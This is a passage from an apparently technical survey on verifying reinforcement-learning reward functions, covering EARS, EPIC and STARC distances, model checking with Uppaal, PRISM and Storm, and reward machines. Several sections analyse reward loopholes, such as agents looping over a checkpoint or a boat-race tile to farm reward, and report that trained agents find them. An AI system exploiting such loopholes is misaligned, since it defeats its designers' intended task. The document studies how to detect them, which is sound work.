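If the reviewer leaves the shortcut out of the coffee list, the discounted reward gets a perfect score of 1 because it ranks the other three trajectories correctly, but the robot would still learn the shortcut. A learning algorithm searches for high returns, so it tends to find the trajectories that a flawed reward overrates, and a list of ordinary behaviour may not include any of them.

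Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, built a reward called Mirage to defeat measures that compare rewards by the returns policies earn under them. The task is to move a point around a wall to a goal. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The researchers measured the distance between the two rewards by how closely their returns were correlated, with 0 meaning perfect correlation and 1 meaning perfect negative correlation. The distance was below 0.00001 on runs of an expert policy, which hardly ever goes near the spot, 0.035 on runs of a random policy, and 0.17 on runs that mixed expert and random moves. Measured by the true reward, agents trained on it earned −5.2 on average, and agents trained on Mirage earned −30.4. Because Mirage was designed to cause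 this problem, it shows that the problem is possible, not that it is common.

Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing trajectories that show qualitatively different behaviour. In the food-and-water grid, they found a correlation of 0.83 between scores from 12 trajectories and scores from 1,200, rising to 0.93 with 25 trajectories. But the trajectories came from agents partly trained on the task's own performance measure. If none of those agents stayed at the water and drank forever, a larger sample of their runs wouldn't reveal a reward that favours doing so.

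### Imagined trajectories

Varied trajectories are hard to collect for some tasks. For example, it would be unethical to give patients the wrong dose of insulin just to obtain bad examples for a ranking. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) use made-up trajectories instead. Their method, EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification), has two stages and never runs the environment.

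In the first stage, a language model plays both a stakeholder and a facilitator in a structured conversation. It starts from a short description of the task and the code that defines what the system can observe. Through the conversation, the model lists things people might care about, drops those it can't measure from the observations, and writes a small Python function, called a feature, for each of the rest. For pandemic lockdowns, the features might be the share of people in critical condition, the strictness of the current rules and the hospital capacity. The model also guesses the lowest and highest total each feature could reach over an episode.

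An imagined trajectory is a list of such totals, drawn at random from the guessed ranges. In the second stage, a labeller compares pairs of these trajectories. For example, the labeller might have to decide whether few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown are better than more cases under looser rules. The two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare.

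The final reward is a weighted sum of the features, so every answer constrains the weights. If Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the lists of totals and the labeller prefers Φ₁, the weights w must satisfy

w · (Φ₁ − Φ₂) > 0

A standard program can find weights that satisfy all the constraints. EARS chooses the next question by looking for a pair of trajectories whose ranking still varies among the weights that fit the answers so far. A second version, for labellers who sometimes make mistakes, assumes that they choose the better trajectory more reliably when the difference in return is larger.

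Describing a trajectory by its totals loses the order of events. Unless a feature records the timing, two epidemics with the same number of critical cases and the same amount of lockdown look identical, even if one government acted before the peak and the other after it.

### Six target rewards

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses for a diabetes patient and a fleet of self-driving cars on a highway. For each task, they used two existing reward functions to represent a stakeholder's preferences. They then measured how well a new reward agreed with each of these, using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient on 500 trajectories.

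The main alternative to EARS was to have a language model write the reward directly. The model got no description of the goals, a realistic one such as a careful stakeholder might write, or a very detailed one that another model wrote after reading the target's code. For EARS, a language model could use the same descriptions to answer the preference questions.

| Target | Reward written from the realistic description | Reward written from the detailed description | EARS with the detailed description |
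|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: few critical cases, loose and stable rules | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin: health first | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: lowest cost | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Highway: speed, safe gaps and comfort | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Highway: speed alone | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

A detailed description often did no better than no description. On the health-first insulin target, the directly written reward scored 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with the realistic one and 0.21 with the detailed one. These are averages of three runs with standard errors of 0.17 to 0.29, so the differences are too small to show that either description helped. Descriptions did help when the goal was simple. The target for highway speed alone is the average speed of all the cars, which takes one sentence to explain, and the score rose from 0.67 with no description to 1.00 with the detailed one.

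EARS did much better than direct prompting on the health-first insulin target, but neither method came close on the highway target that combines speed, gaps and comfort. With the realistic description, EARS did worse than direct prompting on that highway target.

The sixth target, also for the pandemic, adds a penalty for tightening the rules while few people are infected. If nobody is infected, the penalty for moving up one stage is 10, while the penalty for a step under the strictest rules is 0.1. One needless tightening is therefore as bad as 100 steps of the strictest lockdown, in an episode of 192 steps. The realistic description says only that the system should be "very hesitant" about tightening when infections are low, so a reader could not work out the figure of 100 from it. EARS scored 0.73 on this target when the preferences came from the target itself, but only 0.32 when a language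 model inferred them from the detailed description.

A description can also contradict its target. Under the realistic description of the combined highway target, "the attempt counts for nothing" after a collision. The target gives 0 for the step with the collision but keeps the reward the cars earned earlier. A reward that followed the description would therefore rate a long, good drive that ends in a crash lower than the target does, and this would reduce its score.

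### How much the EARS scores establish

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained no agents on the rewards that EARS produced. Training on these tasks is expensive, and they argue that a large and diverse set of trajectories tests the whole ranking, while a trained policy tests only the top. But training searches for the top-ranked trajectories, and the coefficient gives them little weight. Five hundred trajectories make 124,750 pairs, so a reward could place the six worst trajectories above all the others, rank the rest perfectly and still score 0.95.

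The 500 trajectories came from policies at various stages of training on the target reward. They include bad driving and bad dosing but may not include the kinds that a flaw in the new reward would encourage, and Mirage exploits this gap.

The scores based on the target's own preferences are also weaker because some information from the test leaked into their labels. A target reward needs real states and actions, so it can't score an imagined list of totals. The researchers therefore labeled the preferences with a substitute that takes totals as input, fitted to reproduce the target's ranking of the 500 test trajectories. The scores in the table don't have this problem, because a language model provided those labels from the text.

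EARS needed 1,000 to 2,000 answers for the runs with the target's preferences. Learning from real trajectories didn't require substantially fewer, so using imagined ones seems to add few answers. The features matter more, since the scores on the two insulin targets fell from 0.74 and 0.71 to 0.44 and 0.07 when the researchers skipped the first stage and drew totals for the raw observations instead. Nobody has yet tested EARS with human labellers, who would have to judge some physically impossible trajectories.

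### Which differences between rewards matter

When a trusted reward function exists, as it did in these experiments, a program can also compare a new reward with it directly. The comparison has to ignore differences that don't affect the best policies, such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number. It also has to ignore potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999 as a safe way to give a learner hints.

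The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose the coffee robot's starting point has potential 1, a halfway point has 2, and the office, where the episode ends, has 0. With γ = 0.9 and the first step undiscounted, reaching the halfway point adds 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, and going on to the office adds −2. The total is 0.8 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1. If the robot first waits for one step, the additions are −0.1, 0.8 and −2, and their discounted total is −0.1 + 0.72 − 1.62 = −1 again.

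The total is the same because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. (In tasks that end, the final state must have potential 0, or a term for that state also remains.) All trajectories from the same start therefore gain or lose the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change. A bonus for each step in the centre of a lane doesn't cancel, so it can change which policy is best.

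Shaping can change the returns of trajectories from different starting states by different amounts, which can reverse their ranking. Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping leaves the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient unchanged only if the trajectories in each pair share a distribution of starting states. A reviewer who compares a drive from one town with a drive from another could therefore get different scores for two equivalent rewards.

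### Distances to a reference reward

Gleave and colleagues use these facts in a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first converts each reward function R to a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If shaping raises the reward for entering s′, it lowers the average reward for leaving s′ by a matching amount, so the two cancel. The same happens for s, and the last term removes any constant. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions, which removes differences of scale. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

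In one example from the EPIC paper, two grid-world rewards have the same best policy as long as every move succeeds. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, because their best policies differ when the floor is slippery and one route runs beside a cliff. The behavior of a trained agent on a dry floor would not have revealed this difference.

A small EPIC distance limits regret, which is the return lost, by the reference reward, when a system follows the best policy for the new reward instead. The regret is at most

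16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

where D is the distance, ‖R‖ measures the size of the reference reward's values, and K measures how well the sample covers the transitions that the two best policies make. If those policies often make a transition that is rare in the sample, K is large. If the sample omits it entirely, there is no bound. The bound is also loose, since 16/(1 − γ) is already 1,600 when γ = 0.99.

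*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) removes one more harmless difference, in how reward is distributed across an action's possible next states when the average is the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other has the same average as a reward of 1 in both. In a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by scaling, potential-based shaping and this kind of redistribution. STARC distances factor out all three, which requires knowing the transition probabilities or being able to sample from them.

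In return, they give a stronger guarantee. If training moves a system from one policy to another that scores at least as high under the new reward, the loss under the reference reward is at most a constant times the STARC distance times the gap between the best and worst achievable returns. This holds for any two such policies, so it covers training that stops before the optimum. A matching lower bound means that when the distance is large, some such move would cause a substantial loss under the reference reward. EPIC's bound depends instead on the size of the reward's values, which can be far larger than any achievable difference in return.

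Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance. Distances estimated from samples can be inaccurate. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of 0, and the estimated distance between the true reward and its negative was 1.71. The estimates still put the candidate rewards in the expected order, but they were too inaccurate to certify that the two equivalent rewards were equivalent.

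Researchers still use these distances where a benchmark supplies the true reward. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning brought a vision-language model's rewards closer to the true ones, as measured by EPIC. Outside benchmarks, the true reward is rarely available. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, since a result that several methods agree on is more likely to be right. This comparison wouldn't help if all the methods had learned from the same misreading of the requirement.

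## Model checking the reward of a simulated racing car

Preference scores and estimated reward distances depend on a sample of trajectories or transitions, so they can miss whatever the sample leaves out. A model checker instead tests a property in every state that a model can reach and returns a counterexample if the property fails. In *MoVEMo*, Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues (2018) used a model checker on the reward for a simulated racing car. They wrote the reward as a set of small state machines, checked these against formal requirements, and compiled them into the program that gave the reward during training.

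### Checking a threshold for every input

They used Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata, which are finite state machines with clocks. Each transition between states can have a guard (a condition that must hold) and an update (a change to some variables). A transition in one automaton can also trigger a transition in another.

Mallozzi and colleagues explain the method with a toy example made of two automata. The environment automaton puts a new value into a variable x and signals an event. The reward automaton then sets the reward to 1 if x is at most 20, and to −1 otherwise. The requirement "whenever x exceeds 20, the reward is negative" becomes

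AG(x > 20 ⇒ reward < 0)

where AG means "on every path, in every state". To make the search finite, the designer gives x a range and a step size. Suppose x can be any whole number from 0 to 40. The check then goes as follows:

1. From the starting state, the environment automaton can choose any of 41 values, so Uppaal follows all 41 branches.
2. On each branch, the reward automaton sets the reward, which is 1 for the values 0 to 20 and −1 for the values 21 to 40.
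3. Uppaal continues from each of these states. The environment can again choose any value, but this only leads back to states that Uppaal has already visited, so the search ends.
4. In the 21 states with x ≤ 20, the formula holds because its condition is false. In the other 20 states, the reward is −1, so the formula holds there too.

If the designer had typed 25 instead of 20 in the guards, Uppaal would return a run in which x becomes 21 and the reward is 1.

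The environment automaton can jump from any value to any other, so the result covers every sequence of inputs in the range, including sequences that no real car could produce. The designer therefore doesn't need to know how x changes over time. However, the range must include every value that can occur in practice, and the reward automaton must read x after the update, or x could be 30 while the reward is still 1 from the step before. The step size must also be small enough. With steps of 5, the mistyped threshold could go unnoticed. If the reward turns negative only from 25 upwards, the property passes because x never takes the values 21 to 24.

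*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) shows that rounding can matter in practice. Uppaal can't exhaustively analyse models that contain floating-point numbers, so Gu stores them as scaled integers. For example, 2.12 becomes 21,200 at a scale of 0.0001. Uppaal computed a strategy for turning left at an intersection that was safe in the model. With only one decimal place, or with sensor readings half as frequent, simulated cars following this strategy still came closer to an obstacle than the safe distance. With four decimal places and the more frequent readings, this didn't happen in any of 100 simulations.

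### Six automata and two formulas

The racing car drove in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. Mallozzi and colleagues gave it five goals and modelled the goals as automata in which each state has its own reward formula. The program combines these rewards into one number.

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Stay in the middle of the lane | Depends on the distance from the centre, with an extra penalty for continuing to steer the wrong way |
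| Drive at 100 km/h | Depends on the distance from the target speed, with a lower target before curves |
| Avoid damage | A fixed penalty each time the car takes damage |
| Avoid getting stuck | A penalty for not moving forward, and encouragement to try hard steering |
| Avoid other cars | Penalties for being close to a car ahead, behind, to the left or to the right |

The model had six automata with 21 states in total. It may not have covered the last goal, because that goal takes four automata and the lane, speed and damage goals would bring the total to seven. The paper's list of modelled signals also doesn't include the sensors that detect other cars.

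The paper prints two of the properties that the researchers verified. One is that the speed reward should be negative if the car is more than 10 km/h off its target:

AG(going straight ∧ target − speed > 10 ⇒ speed reward < 0)

The formula covers fewer cases than the written requirement. At 85 km/h the difference is 15, so the reward must be negative. At 150 km/h the difference is −50, so the condition is false and the formula allows any reward, including a positive one for speeding.

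The other property is that the overall reward should be positive if the car is undamaged, in the centre of the road and within 10 km/h of its target speed. Its formula requires both "speed error < 10" and "target − speed > 10". If the speed error is the distance from the target, no speed meets both conditions, so the formula holds for every reward function, even one that always returns −1. If the speed error is the speed minus the target, the formula covers only cars that are more than 10 km/h too slow, which the property as worded excludes. This could be a misprint, although Mallozzi (2021) reprinted both formulas unchanged in a doctoral thesis, *Designing Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*. A designer can catch conditions that never hold by using Uppaal to search for a reachable state that satisfies them.

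Mallozzi and colleagues report that verification helped them fix bugs in their reward functions, but neither the paper nor the thesis describes any of them. The case therefore shows that the method can handle a reward of this size but gives little evidence about which faults the method catches.

After verification, the researchers translated the automata into a monitor using Larva, a tool that generates Java programs. Guards and updates carry over directly, and clocks become timers. The monitor runs alongside the simulator and sends the reward to the learner. This avoids errors from rewriting the verified reward by hand, but the translation or the sensor readings could still be wrong.

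They compared this reward with a standard formula for TORCS. Without other cars on the track, agents trained with this reward needed 2.1 hours on average to learn to drive and complete 20 laps, compared with 3.4 hours for the standard formula. They also spent 84% of the time in the centre of the road instead of 61%. With other cars, they needed 12.0 hours instead of 13.1 but were stuck more often (37% against 30%). The two reward functions are different, so the results don't show how much the verification contributed. Training on the same automata with and without the bug fixes would have tested that.

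### Static analysis of ordinary reward code

Most designers write rewards as ordinary code, not as automata. A static analyser, which examines code without running it, could check the range and sign of each term, check that units match, and find terms whose conditions no input can satisfy. Very little has been published on this, and no work from 2025 or 2026 seems to do it.

Recent papers on related subjects take other approaches. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) uses a static analyser to score a language model's programs as part of the reward. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, advises designers to verify that a proxy reward tracks success on the actual task, which requires data on that success. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) builds monitors that give rewards according to temporal logic formulas,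 which resembles the Larva half of MoVEMo.

The standard TORCS formula shows what a sign check could find. Mallozzi and colleagues print it as

R = V cos θ − V sin θ − V·|d|

where V is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track and d is its distance from the centre. The middle term is there to penalise sideways movement. But sin θ is negative when the car points to one side, which turns the penalty into a bonus. At 100 km/h on the centre line, the reward is 100 for driving straight, 0 at an angle of 45° and 141 at −45°. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, could find such an angle if the designer had it look for cases where the middle term adds reward. Using the absolute value of sin θ fixes the problem, and the code that ran may already have done so.

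### Right at every step, wrong in total

Mallozzi and colleagues gave positive rewards only to good states and negative rewards only to deviations from the goal. A reward function can follow this rule at every step and still favour the wrong behaviour.

Suppose a car drives a course with ten checkpoints, eight steps apart. The last checkpoint is the finish line. The car gets +1 whenever it drives onto a checkpoint and −1 for each step off the track. The episode ends at the finish or after 100 steps. The property AG(off the track ⇒ reward < 0) holds. But the car can back off a checkpoint and drive onto it again in two steps, earning another +1 each time.

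| Course of events | Return | Return with a bonus of 30 for finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight to the finish (80 steps) | 10 | 40 |
| Go back and forth over the first checkpoint until time runs out | 47 | 47 |
| Go back and forth ten times, then finish at step 100 | 20 | 50 |

The best policy never finishes without the bonus, but adding it only makes the policy waste 20 steps and finish at the last moment, and a larger bonus wouldn't change that. Discounting doesn't help much either. With γ = 0.9 and no bonus, going back and forth returns 2.27, while driving straight to the finish returns 0.76.

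The property can't reveal any of this, because it constrains single steps while the objective is a sum over steps. If the model recorded which checkpoints the car had passed, the designer could add the property "no checkpoint gives a reward twice" and see it fail, but a designer who thought of that property would already have found the loophole.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) include a similar loophole in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments. A boat should sail clockwise around a ring of eight tiles. The board printed in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) shows arrow tiles alternating with plain ones. The boat gets +3 for entering an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow and −1 for every step. A lap earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 in eight steps. Moving on and off one arrow tile earns 3 − 2 = 1 in two steps, the same rate. From the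 starting corner, both policies receive +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on, so each earns 50 over 100 steps and their returns are equal under any discount factor. According to *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), agents trained on this reward discover the exploit by themselves.

### Adding up the reward inside the model

The designer can track the total reward in a model checker by adding a variable for it. Driving straight to the finish earns 10 without the bonus, so the designer can use Uppaal to search for a run whose total exceeds 10 before the car has finished. Uppaal would return a run in which the car drives back and forth over a checkpoint.

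Gu checked a running total of this kind. The study's reward automaton keeps separate totals for safety, progress and comfort. While the car is too close to an obstacle, the safety total falls and the other two stop rising. One query checks whether the weighted sum of the three totals is at most zero whenever the car is too close. Queries like this exposed mistakes in the weights, such as letting accumulated progress outweigh the penalty for unsafe driving. Gu used the queries to choose the weights of an ordinary reward function before training, and they took less than 20 seconds on a laptop.

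The query on the weighted sum is too strict as printed, though. All three totals rise during normal driving, so with positive weights the sum is already above zero when the car first gets too close. Counting only the reward earned since the danger began would avoid this.

### Computing the best policy

With a running total, the designer still has to choose a threshold. In a small model, a program can instead compute the best policy and test the requirement on it. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm can do this in four steps:

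1. The designer writes the environment as a Markov decision process, with labels such as "finished" on the relevant states.
2. The program computes the highest average return that any policy can achieve.
3. It exports a policy that achieves this return.
4. It fixes the policy's choices in the model, and computes how likely the result is to meet the requirement.

For an episode of limited length without discounting, the program can do the second step by working backwards from the end. If Vₖ(s) is the best average return from state s with k steps left, then V₀(s) = 0 and

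Vₖ(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′) ]

where r is the reward, P is the probability of each next state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. For example, a car on the first checkpoint with two steps left can earn 1 by backing off and returning, or 0 by driving on. The program carries such comparisons back to the start, where the best return is 47 without the bonus. It then finds that the best policy has a zero probability of finishing. Nobody has to think of the loophole first.

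PRISM's *Strategies* manual page describes how to export the policy as a readable list of actions or as a new model with the choices fixed, which PRISM can load to test further properties.

Testing one optimal policy isn't enough when several policies tie for the best return. In the boat race, the program might export the policy that sails laps, and the reward would pass. PRISM's *Multi-objective Properties* page describes a type of query that can check all the tied policies. The designer first computes the best return, then has PRISM find the lowest probability of completing a lap among all policies that achieve at least that return. For the boat race this probability is 0, so the reward isn't optimality-preserving. Setting the threshold slightly below the best return also covers nearly optimal policies, which is useful because training often stops early.

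*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines its models with non-negative rewards only, so a reward that includes penalties may need adjusting. In the boat race, the designer can remove the negative values by adding 1 to the reward at every step. Every episode lasts 100 steps, so all returns rise by 100 and their ranking stays the same. In the checkpoint race, the same change would reward the car for not finishing. One solution is to let a finished car stand idle until step 100 and still collect the extra 1 per step.

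### What the exact check costs and assumes

The number of states grows quickly with the detail of the model. Volk and colleagues model a children's board game about picking fruit. A reduced version has 90 states and the full game has about 22,500. The checkpoint race needs about 8,000, for 81 positions and 101 step counts, if we leave out positions off the track. A racing car with 1,000 positions along the track, 20 across it, 36 headings and 30 speeds needs 21.6 million. Adding one opponent with its own position and speed would raise this to about 13 trillion. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm (Extended Abstract)* (2016) describes Storm's compressed format for very large models, but compression doesn't always solve the problem. Gu reports that in earlier experiments with Uppaal, the time to compute a safe driving strategy grew exponentially with the maximum driving time.

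The exact check also requires more information about the environment. The check on x allowed any value to follow any other, so its result holds however x changes within its range. To compute a best policy, the designer has to supply the probability of every outcome of every action, such as how often the car skids in a curve. If these numbers are wrong, the best policy may change. Storm can also work with ranges, such as a skid probability between 1% and 5%, but the result still doesn't hold for all transition probabilities, which Alur and colleagues require.

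A designer who has an accurate model and a formal requirement may not need a reward, since the same programs can directly compute a policy that maximises the probability of meeting the requirement. The check is therefore most useful on a small version of the real task, such as a short track with the same reward rules as the full simulator. If a car can gain reward by going back and forth over a checkpoint on the short track, it probably can in the simulator too. Finding no loophole is weaker evidence, because a loophole that involves other cars can't appear in a model without them.

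## A coffee-delivery task written as a reward machine

Unlike the racing car's automata, which react to speeds, distances and clocks, a reward machine reads only named facts, such as "at the office", so it is often small enough for a program to check completely without a model of the environment. Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed reward machines in 2018, mainly to speed up learning by showing the learner how the reward is structured.

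In its simple form, a reward machine consists of:

- a finite set of states, with one starting state and usually some terminal states that end the episode
- a set of facts that can be true or false at each step
- a transition function δᵤ(u, σ), which gives the next state when the machine is in state u and σ is the set of facts that are true
- a reward function δᵣ(u, σ), which gives a number for the same inputs

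The labelling function, which is separate from the machine, supplies σ.

The coffee task needs three facts: "coffee" (the robot is at a coffee station, where it picks up a cup), "office" and "decoration". The machine has four states. It begins in *start* and moves to *carrying* when the robot has coffee. The other two states, *delivered* and *failed*, are terminal.

| State | Facts | Next state | Reward |
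|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Decoration | Failed | 0 |
| Start | Coffee, no decoration | Carrying | 0 |
| Start | Neither | Start | 0 |
| Carrying | Decoration | Failed | 0 |
| Carrying | Office, no decoration | Delivered | 1 |
| Carrying | Neither | Carrying | 0 |

Under the plain reward, the robot could make up for a breakage by delivering sooner. The reward machine ends the episode with no reward when something breaks, so the shortcut returns 0 and the route that breaks nothing has the higher return at every discount factor.

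Discounting can still favor a riskier route when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the robot breaks a decoration half the time on a 6-step route. With γ = 0.9, that route's value is 0.5 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.27, while the 20-step clean route is worth 0.12. In an office with no clean route, breaking a decoration and standing still both return 0, so the robot has no incentive to avoid breakages.

### Pairing the machine with the office

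Arriving at the office earns 1 if the robot has coffee and 0 if it doesn't. The robot's position therefore doesn't determine the reward, and a learner that sees only positions can't tell whether to head for the coffee or the office. The solution is to give the learner the machine's state as well. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The robot is in cell s and the machine is in state u. The robot takes action a and arrives in cell s′.
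2. The labelling function computes the facts σ = L(s, a, s′).
3. The machine moves to u′ = δᵤ(u, σ) and outputs the reward δᵣ(u, σ).
4. The learner updates its estimate for taking action a in the pair (s, u), and continues from (s′, u′).

The next pair and the reward depend only on the current pair, the action and chance, so the pairs form an ordinary Markov decision process. Standard learning algorithms work on it without modification. The office grid has 12 × 9 = 108 cells and the machine has two non-terminal states, so there are 216 pairs.

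Some learning methods are faster but lack this guarantee. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe one that learns a separate policy for each transition of the machine. Its policy for fetching coffee sends the agent to the nearest station, even when using a more distant one would make the whole trip shorter.

### Checking the transitions

In each non-terminal state, every input should match exactly one transition. Three facts can be true or false in 2³ = 8 combinations, so a program can try all eight in both states and count the matching transitions. If the designer had written "office" instead of "office, no decoration", an input with both office and decoration true would match two transitions, one leading to *delivered* and one to *failed*. Test runs wouldn't reveal this unless the office contained a decoration. With many facts, there are too many combinations to list, but a constraint solver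 can look for an input that matches two transitions or none.

The accepting state, here *delivered*, should also be reachable. The program starts from *start*, follows every transition whose condition some input can satisfy, and marks the states it reaches. If it marks *delivered*, some sequence of facts leads there, but that sequence may not be possible in the office. For example, if a wall surrounds the only coffee station, the machine passes this check even though the task is impossible. Searching over pairs of cells and machine states would find the problem, but it requires a map of the office.

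### A machine that pays for every pick-up

Suppose a designer adds a reward of 0.5 for picking up coffee, to help the learner. The robot can also put its cup down, so the designer adds a fact for this and a transition from *carrying* back to *start*, with a reward of 0. Each transition looks reasonable by itself, but together they let a robot at the coffee station earn 0.5 every two steps, or 25 in 100 steps, by repeatedly picking up the cup and putting it down. Delivering the coffee straight away earns 1.5.

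To find such cycles, a program can compute the best total reward with which the machine can arrive in each state:

1. Set the total for *start* to 0 and leave the others blank.
2. Go through all the transitions. If the total for a state plus the reward of a transition exceeds the total for the next state, raise the latter.
3. Repeat this for as many rounds as there are states.
4. If a total still rises in the last round, some cycle has a positive reward. Tracing the increases backwards gives the cycle.

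In the faulty machine, the total for *start* rises to 0.5 in round 1, when the program follows the transitions for picking up the coffee and putting it down, then to 1 in round 2, 1.5 in round 3 and 2 in round 4. A path through four states that never repeats a state has at most three transitions, so without a cycle with a positive reward, the totals would stop changing by the end of round 3. The check also catches a reward for staying in the same state, such as 0.1 for every step spent carrying coffee. For tasks that are meant to repeat, such as delivering coffee all day, some cycles should have a positive reward, and the designer has to check that only the intended ones do.

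Deducting 0.5 for putting the cup down makes the cycle's total reward zero. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that a machine like this has the same best policies as a reward for the goal alone, provided that no cycle has a positive total and the final reward exceeds anything the system can collect before it. The paper sketches a proof, but the claim fails when outcomes are uncertain.

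For example, suppose the robot has time to visit only one of two coffee stations. Station A always has coffee, but the robot gets from there to the office without a breakage 60% of the time. Station B has coffee 70% of the time, and the robot always gets from there to the office without a breakage. Without discounting, A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.7 under the original machine. With the pick-up reward, A is worth 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 and B is worth 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05. The robot now chooses the station that leads to fewer deliveries, even though the machine meets both conditions. The cycle check rules out endless loops, but it doesn't show that an objective is optimality-preserving.

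### Comparing machines with each other and with the requirement

If two people write machines for the same requirement, a program can test whether the machines always give the same rewards. It runs them side by side from their starting states and tries every input in every pair of states it reaches. If the rewards differ, it reports the sequence of inputs that led there. If it runs out of new pairs without finding a difference, the machines are equivalent.

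Suppose the second author read the requirement as "don't break anything while carrying coffee" and left out the transition from *start* to *failed*. The program would report the sequence decoration, coffee, office, for which the original machine gives 0 and the second author's machine gives 1, so the authors would have a concrete case to discuss.

Two machines with m and n states have at most m × n pairs of states, so if the machines differ, they give different rewards on some sequence of at most that length. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves a similar bound for sequences that can occur in a given environment. This restriction is useful because a difference that appears only on impossible sequences doesn't affect the robot.

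A similar search tests the machine against a formal specification. For "always not on a decoration", the program adds an automaton that switches permanently to *violated* when "decoration" is true. It then looks for an input sequence that leaves the reward machine in *delivered* and this automaton in *violated*. The coffee task's reward machine passes because every decoration leads to *failed* and nothing leads out of *failed*. The program should also check that the machine accepts every sequence that meets the specification, because a machine that never accepts anything would pass the first check.

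The result covers only what happens before the episode ends. The reward machine has already stopped by the time the robot heads back from the office, so it would not register a vase broken on the way. The person who wrote the requirement should decide whether "never" includes the trip back.

### Counting cups and retracing steps

A finite reward machine can't count without a limit. Suppose people order coffee one cup at a time, and the robot should earn a reward only if it delivers exactly as many cups as they ordered. The number of orders could be anything from zero to ten, which is eleven possible counts, so a machine with ten states must be in the same state for at least two of them. From then on, it responds to deliveries in the same way for both counts. If the office never orders more than 20 cups, a larger finite machine is enough.

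Nested tasks cause the same difficulty. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must find treasure in a maze and return by exactly the same path. Pushdown reward machines have a stack, a memory in which only the top item is accessible. On the way in, the machine puts each move on the stack. If the robot moves up, up, right, the top item is "right", so the first move back must be left. The machine then removes "right", which leaves "up" on top, so the next move must be down. This continues until the stack is empty.

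*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses stored variables instead. The Runtime Monitoring Language was designed for checking running software. For example, a specification can store the distance of a move north and require a move south of the same distance. After each event, the monitor reports whether the events so far satisfy the specification and whether later events could change that. The learner also receives the monitor's state. An earlier system did not give the learner this state, and its agents learned history-dependent tasks less effectively.

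These additions make some checks harder:

| Check | With one stack | With two or more unlimited counters |
|---|---|---|
| One transition per input | Still easy | Still easy |
| Accepting state reachable | Possible, with a more complex algorithm | Undecidable |
| No profitable cycle | Harder, because the stack can grow on every round | Undecidable |
| Two machines equivalent | Possible in principle, but very complex | Undecidable |
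| Accepted sequences meet the requirement | Possible if a finite automaton can express the requirement, undecidable in general | Undecidable |

"Undecidable" means that no program can give the right answer in every case. The last column applies to counting reward automata, a 2024 proposal that adds counters to reward machines. As Varricchione and colleagues note, two counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so checking whether such a machine can reach its accepting state amounts to checking whether an arbitrary program halts. The Runtime Monitoring Language can also produce infinitely many machine states, so a search through all of them may never end.

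Limiting the memory makes the number of possible contents finite again, but that number can still be large. With four directions and at most 20 moves, the maze machine's stack can have about 1.5 trillion different contents. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also train policies that are given only the top few items on the stack. In the maze, one item is enough. Their test for whether a shortened view loses anything compares the values of all possible stacks, so it also needs a limit on the stack's size.

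### Machines drafted by language models

Writing these machines by hand takes expertise, and several recent systems use a language model instead. In ARM-FM, one model drafts the machine from a task description and a second model criticises the draft. The critic's instructions resemble the checks above, covering missing events, unreachable states, unintended loops and rewards that an agent could exploit. The critic either approves the draft or lists specific changes, and the process repeats. A person can take the critic's place in any round.

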